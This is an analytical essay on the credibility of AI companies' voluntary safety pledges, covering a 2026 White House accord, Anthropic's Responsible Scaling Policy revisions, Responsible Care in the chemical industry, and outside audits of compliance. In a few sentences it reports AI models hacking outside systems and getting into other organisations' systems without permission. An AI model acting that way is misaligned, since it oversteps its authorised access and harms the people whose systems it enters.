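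A bluff can become worthwhile if the penalty is delayed. In the first setting of the worked example above, the careless firm did not pledge because it would gain 10 by pledging and expected to lose 20 by breaking the pledge. Suppose the trigger is four years away and the firm's managers discount future losses at 20% a year. The loss is then worth 20 / 1.2⁴, or about 9.6, today, which is less than 10, so the firm pledges. If the trigger were three years away, the loss would be worth about 11.6, and the firm still would not pledge.

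The signers of the accord began to receive credit at once, before anyone had promised to do anything by a particular date. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the industry, paraphrased the accord's first message as "We agree not to be regulated."

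It is hard to show that the accord led to lighter regulation for the companies. The administration might have left them alone anyway, since it had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. The 2023 commitments didn't prevent government action for long, either. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that officials knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, which is why President Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump later overturned the order.

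The companies would have something to lose by ignoring their promises if they believed that Congress would turn the four layers into law after a conspicuous failure. Politicians would have to make that threat, but Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

The deadlines partly answer this argument by bringing the first test forward to three months after the signing. But even a careless company can pass that test by forming a team and hiring an auditor by the end of December. Keeping the pledge would become expensive if the auditor found a serious fault in a model that was about to earn the company a great deal of money, and the timetable does not cover what happens then.

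### Why careless firms may gain the most

People already trust a developer with a good safety record, so one more promise adds little, but a careless developer may gain a great deal if a pledge makes it look careful. As Patell and Guest argue about aggressive states, the sender with the worst intentions can have the strongest reason to look harmless.

All six companies signed the same joint pledge, so a reader cannot tell from it which of them would have run the controls anyway. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic, whose chief executive was the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Anyone trying to rank the two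 companies would have to look at their conduct rather than the pledge.

The argument depends on the audience knowing fairly little about companies' safety records. A careless company gains the most from signing a pledge while its carelessness is still hidden, and may gain less once its record is notorious, because few people will believe it.

The cheap-talk view also has trouble explaining why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord. Both had joined the 2023 commitments, and if signing cost nothing and brought rewards, they should have signed again. Perhaps they saw a real cost in signing, or perhaps they thought it would bring no reward. Only the first explanation would count against the sceptics.

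The accord was also weaker than what some of its signers had just endorsed. In mid-September, Nautilus reports, Amodei called for slower development until safeguards could catch up, and for regulation requiring transparency, outside audits and permanently embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Two weeks later, their companies signed the accord, which did not mention slowing down.

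The accord is weak evidence about any individual signer, because a text that six rivals and a president must all accept will tend to reflect what the least willing of them can tolerate. By Fearon's reasoning, a sender who chooses a weak signal when a stronger one is available may lack resolve, but that inference would be unfair to at least some of these companies. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

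The December deadlines do not change this, because hiring an auditor costs a careless company about as much as a careful one. It may even cost less if the careless company looks for a lenient auditor. Spence's condition would hold only if careless companies found the audit harder to pass. That would require a standard the company did not write and an auditor with permission to publish the result. Any of the six companies could offer both now, and doing so would distinguish it from the others, which the accord does not do.

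### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a much longer record of joint safety promises. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public trust in chemical companies collapsed. The main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1988 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to subscribe to guiding principles and six codes of practice, covering matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Members assessed their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

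In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They had unusually good data because American law requires many factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by how harmful they were and compared each plant's releases with what they expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Their data covered 1987 to 1996, including years before and after the programme began.

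"Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (King and Lenox, 2000) found that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental program, attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, and that its members cleaned up more slowly than companies outside it. The first result fits the argument that careless firms gain most from signing. The second suggests that joining did not reform them.

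However, members and non-members may have differed in ways the data did not capture. The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and may have found it harder to cut pollution for reasons unrelated to the programme. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants, and the regulatory pressure on those plants, to predict whether the company would join. Membership still appeared to raise a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution, by an average of 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme, while pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

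The same two researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. So a programme without penalties seems to have done rather well at one of its aims despite failing at another.

A plausible explanation is that an explosion is visible and wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution attracts less attention and mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary pledge works best where a company already has its own reasons to keep it. For AI developers, preventing a model from breaking into a well-known company's servers may resemble preventing explosions, while spending months testing for a danger that has not yet appeared looks more like cutting pollution.

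Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Michael Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies' share prices less once the programme existed. Investors apparently gave the industry some credit for a scheme whose members were lagging on pollution, as sceptics would predict.

The comparison with AI has limits. Responsible Care originally relied on members to assess themselves, and the trade association made independent certification compulsory only in the 2000s, whereas the White House accord includes outside auditors from the beginning. But King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because a law forced both to publish their emissions, and the accord does not require its signers to publish any of their auditors' findings.

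## The case against binding one company alone

Some of Anthropic's staff came to think the company had promised too much. In 2023 it said it would stop training more powerful models whenever it could not make them safe, and in February 2026 it dropped that promise. It argued that if one company pauses while less careful rivals carry on, the world may end up in more danger than before.

People who take this view can accept that a pledge changes what a company does, but they object to what this pledge would have made Anthropic do.

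### The promise to pause

The first RSP, published in September 2023, consisted of **if-then commitments**, which tied stated protections to stated levels of capability. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

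A developer that must have protections it hasn't built yet has to wait until they are ready. Anthropic said this on the policy's second page, in a passage the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its next models if its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures.

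METR had advised companies to leave themselves a way out. If a rival's recklessness made restraint pointless, a company might carry on, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities plainly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first escape clause was narrower than this. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, trace how the clause grew:

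| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards were not ready | What a rival's behaviour could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy the model | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
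| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards |

Anthropic said that if it used the second version's clause, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that Anthropic had also loosened some details before 2026. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it had models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the relevant dangers did not depend much on theft by employees, which may well be right, but it decided this in the same month that it first had to meet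 the standard.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own list is fairly modest, and a company can do everything on it without stopping work on its next model. Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters that block dangerous requests and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. If its models become able to help expert teams create new weapons of this kind, it will extend similar protections to more uses. If its models become able to automate AI research, it will keep central logs of all critical development work and search them for signs of trouble.

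The industry-wide list is much more demanding. Under it, a developer should be able to make "a strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For the most capable models, this would probably require security that could stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic had presented some of these measures as its own obligations, but now said it could not commit to following them alone.

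Two kinds of document are meant to make up for the lost pledge. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable and "not hard commitments". The company grades its own progress. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding weaknesses in its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as everyone in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, based on the company's own comparison.

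The other is the Risk Report, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months. It covers models the company uses internally as well as those it sells, and in it Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the explanation relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, Anthropic must also publish what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its directors, must then approve the report.

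Version 3.0 guaranteed outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic counted a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.0 did keep two promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors, and both apply only to highly capable models:

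- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- **Everyone close is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

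Neither promise applies if a single careless rival is close behind Anthropic, or if Anthropic lacks good evidence about other companies' private work. Under the second version of the RSP, the safeguards stood unless Anthropic decided that a rival's behaviour justified lowering them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from a lower level and adopts stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

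(There is a third promise, to make "a significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. It does not require a delay.)

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made it explicit that the company may also pause in other circumstances, and the policy now says that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. This change addresses a misreading, and Anthropic (2026) called it a clarification, but it adds nothing that anyone could hold the company to. Version 3.2, later that month, was more substantial because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

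The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. By version 3.4, in July, a model met it if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI was plausibly responsible for a doubling in the overall rate of progress. Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The problem is hard, but both promises to delay and the guaranteed outside review depend on this threshold.

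### Pausing while others race

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to Time magazine in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz. He said the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Version 3.0 explains the reasoning in more detail. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused development to build safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of the field, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

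A pause by Anthropic alone would make the world safer only if it avoided more risk from Anthropic's next models than it added from everyone else. Anthropic argues that the added risk could be large, because the company would lose its influence over how others behave.

But *d* could also be negative. Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it could have prompted others to act together. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would instead make Anthropic look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but doubted that anyone could write down in advance the circumstances that would justify one.

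Nobody has measured *d*. Anthropic's own employees estimated it, and the company earns more if it keeps going. Anthropic also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

### The temptation not to see the trigger

Karnofsky also objected that the pledge put pressure on the people who had to apply it. He had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old RSP would then have required protection against theft by governments, and he saw no way to achieve that so quickly without pausing, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable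 decisions.

In the worked example earlier, a firm could respond to the trigger by keeping its pledge, breaking it or withdrawing it. Karnofsky's account adds a fourth option, deciding that the trigger has not arrived. This may be the easiest option when the company does its own testing and the results are ambiguous. The harder the pledge is to keep, the more tempting this becomes, so a very demanding pledge can make a company's safety tests less trustworthy.

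Anthropic's own records show how ambiguous the results had become. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it released version 3.0, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for its stronger models. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and the duty to make a formal case for safety once a model crossed it.

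The same problem had arisen with biological risks. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. It then supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but the results were still unclear. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. When Anthropic wrote the original RSP, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but a risk that merely can't be ruled out gives them little reason to do so.

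### Rules written too early

Karnofsky also thought companies were bad at predicting which promises they would later be glad to have made. He suspected that pressure to meet the ASL-3 security standard had led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures against model theft, and perhaps to neglect duller work that would have made it more secure in general. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may do what it literally requires but ignore its purpose.

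No company could meet some of the security requirements. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

He still thought pledges could be useful. He credited the RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, because the goal was public and people in many teams had to cooperate to reach it. He thought this worked because the target was difficult but achievable. The Roadmap is an attempt to set more targets of that kind.

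This part of Karnofsky's case persuades me more than the rest, partly because it includes a success as well as a failure. It supports setting better targets, but it doesn't by itself justify removing the consequence for missing them. He thought that embarrassment and poor performance reviews would still be a strong incentive. They may be enough for a goal that requires little sacrifice from the company, such as better testing of filters, but they are unlikely to make it hold back a model it badly wants to release.

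### Was the change right?

Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but came to see it more positively. They thought Anthropic had three options when it faced requirements it could not meet. It could keep the pledge and pause, which they had already thought unlikely and which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little to the risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, say why, and offer something else instead. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

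They still listed several drawbacks. The pledge had raised the stakes of releasing a dangerous model, and a Risk Report showing high risk will cause less outcry than a broken promise. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to remove from its reports. Other companies might cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their policies without adopting its new reports. And if Anthropic believes that only collective action can solve the problem, it should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

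They also pointed to promises Anthropic could have made on its own, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. None of these would require a pause, so the collective action argument does not explain why Anthropic did not make them.

Chris Painter of METR had a different worry, that risk could rise gradually without ever causing alarm if there were no fixed threshold to give everyone a moment to object.

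Amodei has since moved some way towards restraint without returning to the pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants laws that would slow it down. He also says that Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for others to do the same. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that by the end of November the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic evidently does not think that every costly step has to wait for its rivals, but it objects to promising such steps years in advance.

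I think the change was defensible as policy, given that Anthropic was not going to keep the old promise. Whether the company should have been willing to keep it is harder to answer and depends mostly on *d*.

### Was a promise broken?

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, agreed that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he called "obviously unworkable". He also thought that Anthropic had broken a promise and that people should hold it to account. These opinions are consistent, though much of the argument in 2026 failed to distinguish them.

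Habryka's evidence was mostly what employees had told him. He said Anthropic staff had described the RSP to him more than a dozen times as binding the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some told him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from government-backed hackers. Karnofsky was an exception, he said, and had always described the policy as something weaker.

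In a written exchange, a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage about pausing and called such criticism lazy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said that people had misread his reply. He said he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He added that the plan behind these policies had always depended on governments turning them into law, which now looked very unlikely, so people should have less faith in the plan.

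Hubinger's defence is correct about the literal question he was answering. But the critic wanted to know whether Anthropic would really stop, and a reader of Hubinger's reply would have concluded that it would. Mowshowitz sided with Habryka for roughly this reason. He also argued that Anthropic had benefited from that impression, and compared the episode with the earlier dispute over its private assurances about the frontier.

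Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked whether Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He said that this showed poor judgement and that he was among those at fault. He also accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, but he disputed the point about regulation, saying the company had hoped that voluntary commitments would make laws easier to pass.

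Thomas also revealed that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025. So outsiders relied for about a year on a pledge that influential people inside the company already wanted to replace.

Anthropic's best defence is that the RSP always allowed for revisions and had an escape clause from the beginning. Karnofsky said he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what, or of people who had made important plans because of those promises. It is reasonable to ask for such examples, although someone who took a job because of a private conversation is unlikely to have a record of it.

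The escape clause doesn't help Anthropic much, however. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but Anthropic did not say that this had happened. It instead used its general power to rewrite the policy. Because it withdrew the pledge openly before it had to act on it, it faced the consequences of withdrawing rather than the penalty for a breach. Mowshowitz gave it credit for this, since waiting until the day it wanted to release a dangerous model would have damaged trust much more.

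So Anthropic did not break the rules of its own document, but several of its employees gave assurances that went further than the document, and the company did not correct them. People who relied on those assurances have good reason to say that a promise was broken and to discount the next one. When Thomas described Anthropic as "committed" to parts of the new policy, Habryka and Mowshowitz both objected to the word and suggested "intending" instead.

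### How other companies allow for rivals

Anthropic made its promises depend on competitors, and so did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the frameworks they published in 2025, though in rather different ways.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was much looser. It said whether the company adopted the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it set no procedure for deciding.

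Meta's framework of February 2025 required it to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic attacks. The requirement would not apply if a rival's model already gave the same help, because Meta's model would not then be unique.

These differences matter because an escape clause does the least damage to a pledge when a company can't use it without outsiders noticing. OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its clause, which would give critics something to react to. Meta could reach the same result by concluding, in its own assessment, that nothing had been triggered.

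### What a conditional pledge can show

If a careful company expects its close rivals to keep going regardless of what it does, it cannot honestly promise to stop alone. But if it says nothing, it looks the same as a company that does not care about safety. A conditional pledge lets it say that it would accept a limit if its rivals did.

The worked example can show when this is informative. A firm gains 10 from being believed, expects to lose 20 if it breaks its pledge, and loses 25 if it withdraws the pledge. Suppose that the dangerous capability is certain to arrive and that there is a 60% chance that the firm's rivals will accept the same limits. If the careful firm stops, it loses 6 if its rivals accept and 22 if they don't, because it then loses ground to them. The careless firm loses 30 by stopping in either case.

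| Pledge | Careful firm's expected cost | Careless firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| "We will stop" | 11.6: does not pledge | 20: does not pledge |
| "We will stop if our rivals do" | 3.6: pledges and would keep it | 12: does not pledge |

Neither firm would make the unconditional pledge, so observers couldn't learn which one is careful. The careful firm's expected loss from that pledge is 11.6, from a 60% chance of losing 6 and a 40% chance of losing 20, because it would break the pledge if its rivals raced ahead. Only the conditional pledge distinguishes the two firms. Rivals and governments also learn from it that at least one company would keep to a common limit, which they need to know before they try to negotiate one.

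The result holds only if the condition is likely to be met. If the chance that rivals accept falls to 30%, the careless firm's expected cost drops to 6, and it makes the pledge too because it will probably never have to keep it. A firm gives up very little by promising to stop once everyone else has stopped if everyone knows that someone will refuse.

Anthropic's version takes effect only if all the rivals close to the company have strong safeguards. If there were five such rivals, each 90% likely to comply and deciding independently, the chance that all five would comply would be 59%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. A pledge to match most of the leading developers, or a named few, would be more likely to take effect, so it would reveal more about the company that made it.

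Someone also has to be able to tell whether the condition has been met. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions only "as far as we can tell", and Karnofsky admitted that it is very hard for the company to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. If Anthropic cannot find this out, a rival that did everything asked of it might still not trigger the promise.

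## Whether outsiders can detect a broken pledge

If Anthropic struggles to learn what safeguards its competitors have, journalists, legislators and customers are unlikely to do better. Researchers and campaigners have tried to check whether companies kept their pledges, mostly by comparing what companies promised with what they later published. They are good at spotting missing documents but can rarely tell whether a company did the work a document describes.

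### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check such pledges from outside, using the eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House. Because the commitments included no test of success, they turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. Three indicators cover the promise to protect model weights: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

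They then searched material the companies had released by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if a public document showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they found no such document. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

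The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Some promises fared much better than others:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | All 16 companies met it |
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | Average of 92%, partly because many of the companies make no such models |
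| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Average of 34%, with eight companies at zero |
| Protect model weights | Average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero |
| Share information with governments | Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it |
| Help citizens understand the technology | No company met it |

The one promise in this table that every company met is one they would have kept anyway, since companies like to advertise what their models can do. The same may be true of other promises. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments were closer to the first group's existing business practices.

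The researchers scored only companies that had signed the pledge, and only after they signed, so their results cannot show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. For chemical plants, King and Lenox could compare behaviour before and after signing, and compare signatories with non-signatories.

### Why a high score does not prove that a company kept its word

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them if it published nothing about them. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences might help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

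High scores can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues used only what each company said about itself and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They thought this was fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. But a company could also get the point for a security rule that its staff ignored.

They also gave a company credit for a step in the right direction even if its other actions undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

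A published policy may be only weak evidence that a company is keeping its pledge, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 companies make a pledge and 10 keep it. Nine of the companies that keep it publish a policy describing what they do, and so do six of those that break it, because a policy takes little effort to write. Of the 15 companies with a policy, nine, or 60%, kept their pledge. That is not much higher than the 50% an observer would have guessed without reading anything.

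Observers learn more from silence in this example, since four of the five silent companies broke the promise. But if careful companies have a good reason to keep quiet, as they may about security, observers learn little from silence either.

OpenAI's 83% score therefore means that it published more evidence about its commitments than the other companies did, not that it kept 83% of them. Publishing this evidence is still useful because critics and employees can check published claims.

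### A deadline that anyone could check

A promise to publish something by a certain date avoids most of this difficulty, because the document is what the company promised. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to publish their safety frameworks by the summit in France, which began on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a technology watchdog group, graded each company in a public tracker. The grades are one group's opinion of the policies as written and, where there was evidence, of how companies had carried them out.

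Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six signatories an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft had published frameworks but left their risk thresholds vague.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but deciding whether the framework fulfils the commitment takes judgement. Meta published one in February 2025, and The Midas Project still counted Meta among the ten companies that fell short. By December 2025, METR could find published frameworks from twelve companies. Four companies had joined the original sixteen signatories by then, so at least eight of the twenty had no published framework.

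### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A promise to publish a safety report with each new model looks almost as easy to check. One test case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually describes its safety tests.

Fortune (2025) pointed out two weeks later that Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the best existing ones. Google could hardly deny that Gemini 2.5 Pro met this condition, because it had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

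Google instead disputed what counted as a release. On 3 April, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But TIME reports that, days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a short model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, it added a longer document with the results of specific tests, which showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

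That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, released by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* that they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they did their testing.

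Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the model's testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It also told TIME that it had given the institute access only after the release.

Outsiders noticed within days that the report was missing, but they could not tell how thoroughly Google had tested the model before releasing it. Five months later, they found out when the government's testers had received the model, but only because a journalist asked and Google chose to answer.

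Other companies have made similar promises hard to enforce. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Its report on Deep Research, a tool released in February 2025, came 22 days late. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no report on it by the end of August.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question company survey. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks.

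Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. Among them were Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who wrote the model of cheap talk between diplomats described earlier.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Published a framework? | Answered the survey? |
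|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No | No |

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Reviewers called this moving the goalposts and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

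This finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. Open revisions are much easier to detect than secret breaches, which gives companies an incentive to break a pledge secretly rather than revise it. In the worked example, the penalty is 25 for withdrawing a pledge and 40 for getting caught breaking it, so a secret breach carries the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of detection is below 62.5%. Critics who punish every open revision but cannot see what companies do internally may push some companies towards secrecy.

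Mistral told Axios that the method behind the institute's index penalises developers of open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral publishes its model weights, so its customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need.

The company has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard for a company that gives its weights away. Open weights also let outside researchers test a model without the developer's permission. But openness does not explain why, almost sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, had not published one either. Anyone could see that both companies had missed the deadline, but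 that did not lead them to publish.

The institute is not neutral either. Axios notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A company can also score badly on two of the institute's indicators without breaking any promise. One records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and the other records whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

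The Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies reflect both evidence about compliance and views about what companies ought to do. The institute says it cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

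In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning its computing power, to this effort, a promise that sounded much more precise than most.

To check this promise, an outsider would have had to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by that July, how much the team was using, and when the team was due to receive the rest. Even the team apparently did not know the schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, quotes a source who said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

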